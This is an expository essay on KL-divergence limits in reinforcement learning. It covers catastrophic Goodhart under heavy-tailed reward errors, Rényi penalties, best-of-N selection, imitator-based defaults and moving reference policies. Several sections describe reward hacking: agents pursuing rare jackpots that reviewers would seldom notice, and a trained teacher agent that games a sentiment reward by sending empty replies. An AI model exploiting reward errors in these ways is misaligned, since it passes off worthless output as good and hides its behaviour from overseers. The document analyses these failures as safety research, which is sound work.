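Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. Their Theorem 2 states that if $V$ is light-tailed, its average under a policy approaches its average under the default policy as the KL divergence between the two goes to zero. Combined with Theorem 3, this implies that catastrophic Goodhart can occur, where a policy diverges very little from the default and earns an enormous average proxy reward, but has only about the same true utility as the default. None of the paper's first three theorems requires the error to be independent of utility.

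*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart is weak by this standard, since the agent does no worse than its default. However, this conclusion relies on light-tailed utility. If extreme losses are also heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to them too, and an agent can cause unlimited average harm with almost no divergence from its default.

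Developers usually allow some divergence, and an agent could use it to improve its answers instead of seeking large errors that inflate its reward. An example shows why it might not. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, errors follow the power law above, and the two are independent. An agent that uses its whole budget of 1 nat on quality gains 1.41 units. If it uses a tenth of a nat to seek errors above a million instead, the gain in quality falls to 1.34 units, but the agent has a 1-in-350 chance of such an error, which adds about 4,300 units to its expected reward. When errors of that size are possible, the division of the budget with the highest expected reward leaves quality less than 0.0001 units above the default.

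Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an informal model of an AI that can vary how good its responses are, how often it exploits the reward and how severely it does so. They expect true utility to end up close to that of the default behaviour when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence at a target.

Their positive results need stronger assumptions. Under Theorem 4, true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero if utility and error are both light-tailed and utility has no upper bound. The formal statement omits the independence of utility and error, but the discussion lists it as a requirement. Theorems 5 and 6 also require independence, and they replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation, which draws outcomes from the default and keeps only those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, true utility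 returns to its default average if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

The likely source of a high total depends on how the error is distributed. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a total of 10 most likely consists of 5 from each. If the error instead follows the power law, an error of 10 or more has a probability of one in 1,000, whereas a quality of 5 or more has a probability of about three in ten million. Nearly all totals of 10 then come from a large error on an ordinary answer.

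Light-tailed errors guarantee little unless they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but large errors are more common than exceptional quality, so the highest scores go to ordinary answers. The paper gives 0 as the limit of true utility. The limit should be 1, because the better ordinary answers need a smaller error to reach the threshold. With either limit, utility does not keep growing as the threshold rises.

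*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true goal has a low value. Optimisation then drives that value to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. So the relation between the error and the true goal can matter as much as how heavy the tail is, and can reverse the tail's effect.

### Why compounding produces heavy tails

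Heavy tails arise naturally when gains multiply. In the earlier example of wealth that varies by about 1% per step, the logarithm of wealth is a sum of many small random terms, so it is approximately normal and wealth is approximately lognormal. The probability that wealth exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-(\ln t)^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, which is slower than any exponential decay in $t$.

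Suppose wealth starts at 1 and $s$, the standard deviation of log wealth, reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. An agent could multiply average wealth by 1,000 through a steady drift, but this shifts log wealth by 6.9 standard deviations, a divergence of $6.9^2/2$, or about 24 nats. Alternatively, it could follow the default in almost every run and reach a wealth of a billion in one run in a million, which adds 1,000 to average wealth. Under the default, the probability of reaching a billion is about $10^{-95}$, but the agent departs from the default so rarely that the total divergence is only about 0.0002 nats.

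| | Steady drift | Rare jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average wealth | multiplied by 1,000 | raised by 1,000 |
| Typical final wealth | about 1,000 | about 1 |
| Runs with an extreme outcome | most | 1 in a million |
| Total KL | 24 nats | 0.0002 nats |

Making an extreme outcome likely through drift uses many nats, but a jackpot that stays unlikely uses almost none. A total budget of 1 nat limits drift to multiplying typical wealth by about four, yet the same budget would let the agent reach a billion in one run out of 210.

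A per-step cap prevents the agent from following this path to a billion if the cap holds in every situation and no single step can change wealth by much. In the rare run that succeeds, the agent has to depart from its default behaviour by about 0.02 nats at every step, four times the earlier cap of 0.005. Under that cap, the agent can still multiply wealth by 22,000 through steady drift, as calculated earlier.

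Real wealth is limited, so no actual distribution of wealth has an infinite tail. But if the limit is high, it hardly changes the agent's incentives. A limit of a billion, for example, would not reduce the jackpot in the table.

### Tests of reward models

Whether this affects current language models depends partly on how heavy-tailed their reward models' scores are. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens and scored those with Starling.

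The small model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal, and so were Starling's scores for the texts by Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, but the Hill estimate, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly the tail falls, was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results from Llama's texts, since a language model is a more realistic default than random tokens.

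Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. The paper gives the resulting gain in average score as 0.0257, but its inputs give 0.019. Either gain is tiny, whereas the same 13.35 nats could raise the average by about five standard deviations if rewards were normally distributed.

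This is reasonable evidence that jackpots weren't readily available in these two models. It can't exclude them, because a sample of 16,000 provides little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000. In the power-law example, the million-unit jackpot has a default probability of $10^{-18}$. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

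The result doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that true quality falls when developers optimise small reward models too far, since light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility aren't independent in practice, though they also mention that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked so far.

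### Penalising large increases in probability

KL divergence fails here because it counts the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome has become. Rényi divergence can give large increases more weight. For an order α above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability increases, and a quantilizer limits that factor.

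Order 2 already stops the jackpots in the power-law example. Writing the gain as an average under the default and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2(P\|Q)}-1},$$

where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the default. For the power law σ is 0.87, so a budget of 1 nat of $D_2$ limits the gain to 1.1 units. At the three thresholds in the first table, $D_2$ is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, rising where KL divergence falls. The wealth jackpot that takes 0.0002 nats of KL takes 191 nats of $D_2$. The inequality is useful only if the default's variance is finite, and some power laws don't meet that condition.

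*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain under a Rényi budget grows at most as the budget to the power $1/\theta$, apart from constants, when the reward's tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$. An exponent θ of 2 gives a normal tail, 1 gives an exponential tail, and anything below 1 allows a heavy tail. The constants keep the bound above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it shows that the gain is finite but is not very informative for small budgets. The bound also doesn't cover power-law or lognormal rewards, whose tails are heavier still.

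Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under a Rényi limit of order $\alpha$ drops every option whose reward $r$ is below some threshold $t$ and multiplies the default probability of each remaining option by a number proportional to $(r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. At order 2, this multiplier rises in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the threshold, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. At very high orders, the exponent approaches zero, so the remaining options keep nearly their default proportions, as they do in a quantilizer.

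Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it for up to 1,500 steps on scores from a small reward model, then estimated true quality on 128 held-out prompts with a stronger reward model not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, but at the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

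With a KL penalty and transformed scores, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its default, while estimated quality rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, quality typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards instead of transforming the scores.

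Another experiment used an attack that feeds the policy's token IDs directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can then give meaningless sequences very high scores. The heavy tails here came from the reward model's own weaknesses. Under the KL penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, while a separate model's scores for the decoded text rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores tended to rise and then stabilise.

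These results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the Rényi penalty's shape. The main experiments used β = 1 for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders penalized the same policy at least as much as KL did. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have delayed the collapse. The experiments also measured quality with another reward model, which may have its own errors.

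Rényi penalties also do much less against drift than against jackpots. For a steady push, the divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence, so a budget of 50 nats at order 2 allows a shift of about seven standard deviations, compared with ten under KL. A per-step limit on Rényi divergence still lets the total divergence grow in proportion to the horizon. A whole-trajectory budget is also harder to calculate, because Rényi divergence lacks the chain rule that makes total KL divergence the expected sum of per-step divergences.

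### Choosing the best of several answers

Instead of training a model, developers can use best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers from the default and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, and Mroueh gives an upper limit of $\ln N-(N-1)/N$ for the KL divergence, or 3.2 nats for N = 64. The average proxy reward stays finite for any fixed N, but the selected answers may get worse as N grows.

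*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so stretching the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, wouldn't change its choice. The outcome depends on the true quality of the answers at the very top of the ranking. With N = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the 1% of the default's answers that the reward model ranks highest, and these barely affect ordinary measures of the model's accuracy.

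If true utility has a fixed range and the errors are independent of it, the result as N grows depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, true utility approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it plateaus. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a power law, it returns to the default's average.

An example shows why. Half of the answers are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. An answer's score is its worth plus an error, so an answer that scores $s$ has an error of $s-1$ if it is good and $s$ if it is bad. With standard normal errors, an answer that scores 5 is good 99% of the time. With Laplace errors of scale 1, an answer is never more than 73% likely to be good, however high it scores. With errors that follow the earlier power law, an answer that scores 100 is good only 51% of the time, because an error of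 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99.

Normally distributed errors are safe only if they don't depend on quality. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones, an answer that scores 5 is good 1.5% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can then do worse than random choice.

The theory was tested in 162 simulated settings, with N up to 512. In the main tests, quality kept rising with N when errors were normally distributed, but rose and then fell when errors had the heaviest tails. With a milder power law, quality was still rising at N = 512, although under the theory it must eventually fall. Testing up to any finite N therefore cannot show that a larger N would be safe.

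Gui and colleagues studied real reward models using public data on 13 models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average. With a Starling model the same size as the one whose scores Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed, correctness fell by 16.5 percentage points when N rose from 1 to 32. A light tail in the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are good.

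Gui and colleagues then chose a maximum N using half of the data for each combination and tested it on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the maximum improved correctness by about 9 percentage points over always using 32 answers. The quality of the top-ranked answers predicted very well where a maximum would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores predicted this poorly.

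In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use only the scores. For each prompt, they apply a version of the Hill estimator to the highest scores to choose between an exponential weighting, which corresponds to a KL penalty, and a more cautious linear one. They first scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" here means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores.

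The tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Plain best-of-N often lost true quality as N grew, and the linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher quality than the linear one and did not decline later. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers. Gui and colleagues' finding about score spread also gives some reason for doubt, but they lacked the data for a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

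### Clipping the reward

The simplest reply to Theorem 1 is to cap the reward. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, and if the cap is low enough, rare extreme outcomes earn little extra reward. Developers of agents for Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues accept that modifying the reward this way can be harmless, especially where the original reward wasn't the real goal.

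Clipping rewards is harder to rely on when the real goal is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits should count in full. Suppose it chooses between a safe trade that earns 0.9 and a risky one that earns 1 with 99% probability and loses 1,000 otherwise. Clipping profits to between −1 and 1 removes an incentive to seek absurd gains, but it also makes the loss of 1,000 count as a loss of 1. The risky trade then scores 0.98 on average, so the agent prefers it, even though its true average is a loss of about 9.

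Rewarding the logarithm of wealth would avoid part of this problem. In the compounding example, the logarithm is normally distributed, and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion adds only 0.00002 to the average score. Large losses still count heavily. But this reward gives an agent little reason to pursue rare, valuable successes, even though its developers may want it to pursue them.

The ceiling also has to apply to each outcome's reward. If developers limit only the average reward, for instance by passing it through a function that levels off, the agent can still approach that limit with the least divergence by pursuing rare, extremely high rewards. Kwa and colleagues show that near-optimal policies then have true utility close to the default policy's, because once the average reward is high enough, the agent benefits only from reducing its divergence.

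### Whether training would find the jackpots

The theorems prove that policies with a high proxy reward and almost no divergence exist, but they don't prove that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both keep growing during training, in which case true utility might improve too.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give some evidence that current training methods don't find the policies with the lowest divergence for a given reward. On a safety task and a summarisation task, they compared the common training algorithms PPO and GRPO with the highest reward theoretically possible for each amount of KL divergence. Both algorithms fell well short, while best-of-N came close. But diverging more than necessary doesn't make a policy safer, since the policy may still exploit errors in the reward.

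Trial-and-error training also can't reinforce a jackpot until the agent has hit one, and an event with a default probability of $10^{-18}$ will almost certainly not occur in a billion attempts. But the agent may reach such an event gradually. Under the power law, the best of a million attempts typically scores about 100, more than a hundred standard deviations above the average, and a single result like that can dominate an update to the model. Developers who examine the highest rewards during training should be able to spot such outliers.

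There would be less warning from an agent that understood how its reward worked and could plan a route to a jackpot it had never tried. After training, the behaviour would be hard to detect. If an agent seeks a jackpot in one run in a million, a reviewer who reads a thousand randomly chosen runs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Over a million runs, the agent has a 63% chance of seeking one at least once.

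## When the default is uncertain or keeps changing

The previous sections described limits on how far an agent can depart from a known, fixed default policy. But developers who want an agent to behave roughly as trusted people would can't look up how likely those people are to take each action, so they train a model to imitate them and measure departures from the model. Defaults also change, because people form habits and developers often replace the reference policy during a long training run.

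### Staying close to an imitation

A model can imitate people very well and still be a poor default for an agent to stay close to. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator matches them except that it takes this action once in a thousand times. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that training an imitator normally makes only the people's divergence from the imitator small. This puts no limit on how far an agent that stays near the imitator can be from the people.

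A reward-seeking agent can also look for the imitator's errors and amplify them. If the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to something the people it imitates would never do, the agent can make it certain with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator.

A careful imitator will make many such errors in new situations. Its data record what people did in the situations they met, and many rules fit those data equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The imitator can't exclude these rules, so it has to give each of them some probability, and by Occam's razor the simple ones get more. "Do whatever brings the most reward" is a simple rule, even if following it takes elaborate plans.

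### The cost of a simple rule

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could describe the people's behaviour a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what the people do. Their Theorem 1 shows that once an event happens for the first time, such as a stock index passing a certain round number, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. This limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, plus a small constant for the remaining code.

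The proof starts from any program that predicts the people well and adds an instruction to pursue the target reward once the event has occurred. If the addition takes Δ bits, the altered program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Until the event occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The same holds for every program the imitator considers, so the altered programs together hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. If an agent now follows the added instruction, the imitator gives any sequence of its actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the agent gives it. Hence

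$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{2^{-\Delta}}=\Delta\ln 2\approx 0.69\,\Delta,$$

where ξ is the imitator. (The published bound divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it about twice as loose.) If the added instruction took 100 bits, the agent could follow it for the rest of its life for at most 69 nats.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. The imitator bases each prediction on the whole history, which now includes the agent's own actions. After the agent has followed the new rule for a while, the imitator assigns high probability to it continuing, so each further step adds almost nothing to the total. Over a million steps, 69 nats averages about 0.00007 nats per step.

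The amount of training data doesn't appear either. More data reduce the weight of programs that predict badly, but the altered programs have predicted exactly as well as the originals. Data help only because an event that has already occurred can no longer trigger the new rule, and this helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

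The bound applies to the agent's total departure over its lifetime, because the agent can wait for a suitable event and then make most of its departure at once. In the example, a total limit of 50 nats might exclude the rule, but a limit of 50 nats per month would let the agent adopt it in two stages if it can resume where it left off. A penalty on departures has a similar weakness. At β = 0.5, the total penalty for following the rule is at most about 35 units of reward. An agent that can earn no more than 10 units over its lifetime would not accept a penalty that large, but one that earns reward at every step will find the rule worthwhile if it runs for long enough.

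This result may not carry over to real systems. The theorem shows that a policy can get near-maximal reward while staying close to the default, but not that training would find such a policy. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the 100-bit figure is invented. A neural network trained on human behaviour may generalise in a more human way than a mixture of all possible programs. The danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is likely to be bad for people when the reward is imperfect. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work for this premise. They defend the idealisation as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so developers who make their imitators more careful may move closer to the problem.

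Limiting total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this limit raises only the probabilities of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the default is the trusted people's true policy. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the default.

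### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also supplied the teacher's default behaviour. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

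The researchers first tried a constant penalty per nat of divergence, as is usual for language models. Once the agent had discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it. With a penalty large enough to constrain it, the agent never learned anything useful. They then built a hard limit into the network that capped total divergence over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats. Even 20 nats is an average of less than 0.08 per token over the whole transcript.

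With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty reply, the student did too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. They used much of their budget on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral continued the pattern almost by itself. With 10 nats, agents tried the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

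The effect didn't weaken when the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same. The average divergence per token fell, yet the 20-nat agents left a larger share of their lines empty, and the 10-nat agents left about the same share empty.

With ten nats, an agent can always do something that the default does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep ignoring a student in this way, and conclude that the agent is further from people than from the model of people. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't count real conversations. Mixtral may also continue a silence because language models tend to repeat patterns already in a text, whether or not they imitate carefully. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking policies are simple, because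 silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment does show that an agent can find a way to switch a real language model's behaviour while diverging little from the default, and that most of the divergence comes at the start.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that underestimates the probability of every action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to choose.

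Suppose two models are equally plausible. Under one, people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gives C a probability of 0.005, so an agent could choose C with certainty at a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator. The cautious imitator takes the lower probability for each option, which gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. Because it gives C zero probability, the agent cannot choose C under any finite limit on the divergence.

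As long as the true policy is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never overstates the probability of an action. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so an agent kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The size of the set depends on a threshold, α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true policy, the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers don't know that weight and would have to estimate it.

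A lower α makes the imitator safer, but it also admits more models, which disagree more often and so lead to more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer over time. If $q_t$ is the probability of a request at step $t$, the sum of $q_t^3$ over all time is finite. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of requests in $T$ steps then satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t^{3}\Bigr)^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

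The bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, so a run 1,000 times as long is allowed 100 times as many requests for help, or a tenth as many per step. The bound doesn't determine when they occur. Models of people disagree most in new situations, so an agent may stop for help just when someone needs a quick decision. The theorem covers an imitator acting alone, but an agent that pursues reward may enter unfamiliar situations more often.

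In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of how the demonstrator chooses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

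Nobody has built such an imitator for language. The exact version needs too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse replacing it with an ensemble of ordinary models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to people limits what a superhuman agent could achieve. The remedy only restores the limits that would hold if developers knew the people's true policy, so the cautious imitator may still allow whatever those limits allow, such as the rare, extremely high values of a heavy-tailed reward.

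### Effort that turns into habit

Even a perfectly known default can change, because an effortful action becomes habitual when someone repeats it often enough, and the control cost disappears. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues published a study of 96 volunteers who each chose a simple daily action, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch, and reported for 12 weeks how automatic it had become. Where a smooth curve fitted the reports well, automaticity took a median of 66 days to come close to its plateau, with estimates from 18 to 254 days. The longest estimates are extrapolations beyond the end of the study.

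Habits may also explain much of what looks like willpower, because people who do well over years may rarely need to resist temptation. In six studies published in 2015, Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth found that people with more self-control had stronger good habits, and that these habits statistically accounted for much of the link between self-control and outcomes such as success at school. The evidence is largely correlational, but it fits the finding that a few minutes of effort barely affect later self-control.

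Some defaults are also designed to change over time. In 2004, Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into savings. An employee who then does nothing saves more after each rise. At the first company to use the plan, 78% of employees offered it joined, and 80% of those were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Among those who joined, the average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. They had chosen to join, so the plan may have helped people who already wanted to save.

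Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, model how effort might turn into habit. Their simulated agent has two neural networks that receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy $\pi_0$, and the other produces the policy π that the agent follows. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\bigl[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi|\pi_0)\bigr],$$

where $L(\pi_0)$ measures the complexity of the default and $L(\pi|\pi_0)$ is the KL divergence of π from it. The agent can reduce this divergence by returning to its default or by changing the default to match what it already does. The complexity term prevents the default from absorbing everything, so it learns frequent and simple behaviour and leaves exceptions to the other network.

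In one simulation, the agent learned to navigate to either of two goals, one of which came up more often. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the controlling network, the agent ignored its instructions and went to the more frequent goal. In another, the agent earned reward for an action until the reward stopped depending on it. The longer the rewarded training had lasted, the more slowly the agent gave the action up, as in animal experiments. By then the default favoured the action, so the KL penalty, which had at first discouraged the agent from taking it, now discouraged the agent from stopping.

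These simulations reproduce the direction of known effects without fitting their size, and the tasks are far simpler than a career. Still, a moving default can make the total departure much smaller. A person who worked on a goal for 15% of their waking hours against a fixed default of 10% departed from it by 1,430 nats over twenty years. Suppose instead that the person works two percentage points more than their default each year, and the default catches up by the end of the year. They work 12% of their waking hours in the first year and 50% in the twentieth, but the twenty yearly departures add up to only about 130 nats. The last year alone would come to nearly 3,000 nats if measured against the original 10%.

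This assumes that working half one's waking hours becomes a habit as easily as working an eighth of them, which is doubtful. Jobs and families also pull people back toward their earlier defaults. But someone whose effort keeps turning into habit can end up with an exceptional life without needing unusual self-control.

### What happens when the default follows the agent

The earlier example of a steady push of 0.1 per step shows how large the effect can be for an agent. Suppose developers reset the default to the agent's current behaviour every 100 steps, and the agent then pushes 0.1 per step beyond each new default. Its mean movement per step is 0.1 in the first hundred steps, 0.2 in the second hundred, and 10 in the last hundred of a 10,000-step run.

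| After 10,000 steps | Fixed default | Default reset every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence that the penalty counts | 50 nats | 50 nats |
| Average distance moved | 1,000 units | 50,500 units |
| Divergence from the original default | 50 nats | about 169,000 nats |

The penalty is 0.005 nats per step in both cases. With resets, the distance grows with the square of the number of steps, and the divergence from the original default grows with the cube. In a run ten times as long, the penalty would total 500 nats, the quantity would move about five million units, and the divergence from the original default would be about 167 million nats.

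An observer who compares each block of 100 steps with the current default could tell the agent's policy from that default at most 69% of the time, but one who kept the original default could recognise the agent from a single step in the last block.

Resets also weaken a price on departure. If an agent controls every transition, its best policy reweights trajectories by exp(R/β), and if that policy then becomes the default, the next round applies the same factor again. After $i$ rounds,

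$$P_i(\tau)\;\propto\;P_d(\tau)\,\exp\!\bigl(iR(\tau)/\beta\bigr),$$

which is the best policy for the original default with a penalty coefficient of β/i. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state this equivalence. In the choice between A and B from the start, with β = 1 and A worth 1 unit, resets have the following effect.

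| Round | Probability of A | KL from the latest default | KL from the original default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 nats | 0.50 nats |
| 10 | 0.99995 | below 0.0001 nats | 0.69 nats |

Developers who watched only the divergence from the latest default would see it shrink towards zero while the agent abandoned option B. The reward bound also loosens. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 0.5, the limit on total divergence rises from 20 nats to 100 after five rounds.

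A quantilizer loses its guarantee just as quickly. If it samples from the top 10% of default options and its behaviour then becomes the new default, an option can become ten times as likely each round. After six rounds, something that originally happened once in a million runs can become certain.

Resets also make an imitator's errors permanent. If developers had reset the default after the teacher experiment, silence would have become part of the new default, and the agent could have departed from that default by another 20 nats in some other way.

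### Moving references in training

Both kinds of reference are common in machine learning. According to *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some methods penalise divergence from a baseline policy, while others, including the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO, limit the divergence between successive policies. The second approach makes training stable by keeping each update small, but it does not limit how far the policy can drift over many updates. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers who align language models with human preferences almost always use a fixed reference, which is the model as it was after its initial fine-tuning.

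GRPO, a relative of PPO that many developers use to train reasoning models, originally penalised divergence from a fixed reference, but *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that iterative versions can use the current policy instead. The paper's experiments trained models from scratch and used a penalty on divergence from the policy that had generated the latest data. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. So a penalty can matter a great deal for training without measuring distance from the starting point.

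Long training runs combine the two approaches by fixing the reference for a while and then replacing it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers found that the KL term could come to dominate the objective, so that the model hardly changed any more. They therefore sometimes reset the reference to a recent copy of the model, especially when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage of training without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply, but after a reset they recovered and kept rising.

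The final model's average scores were 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model's in mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles. It is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, and at several resets the researchers changed the data, the reward or the length of the answers. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so even the fixed reference restrained the model very little.

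Smaller comparisons give similar results. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, removing resets and the KL penalty together substantially reduced performance, so this result does not isolate the effect of resets. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) describes a robotics-style counterpart of habit formation, in which training repeatedly fits a reference policy to what the agent's planner currently does.

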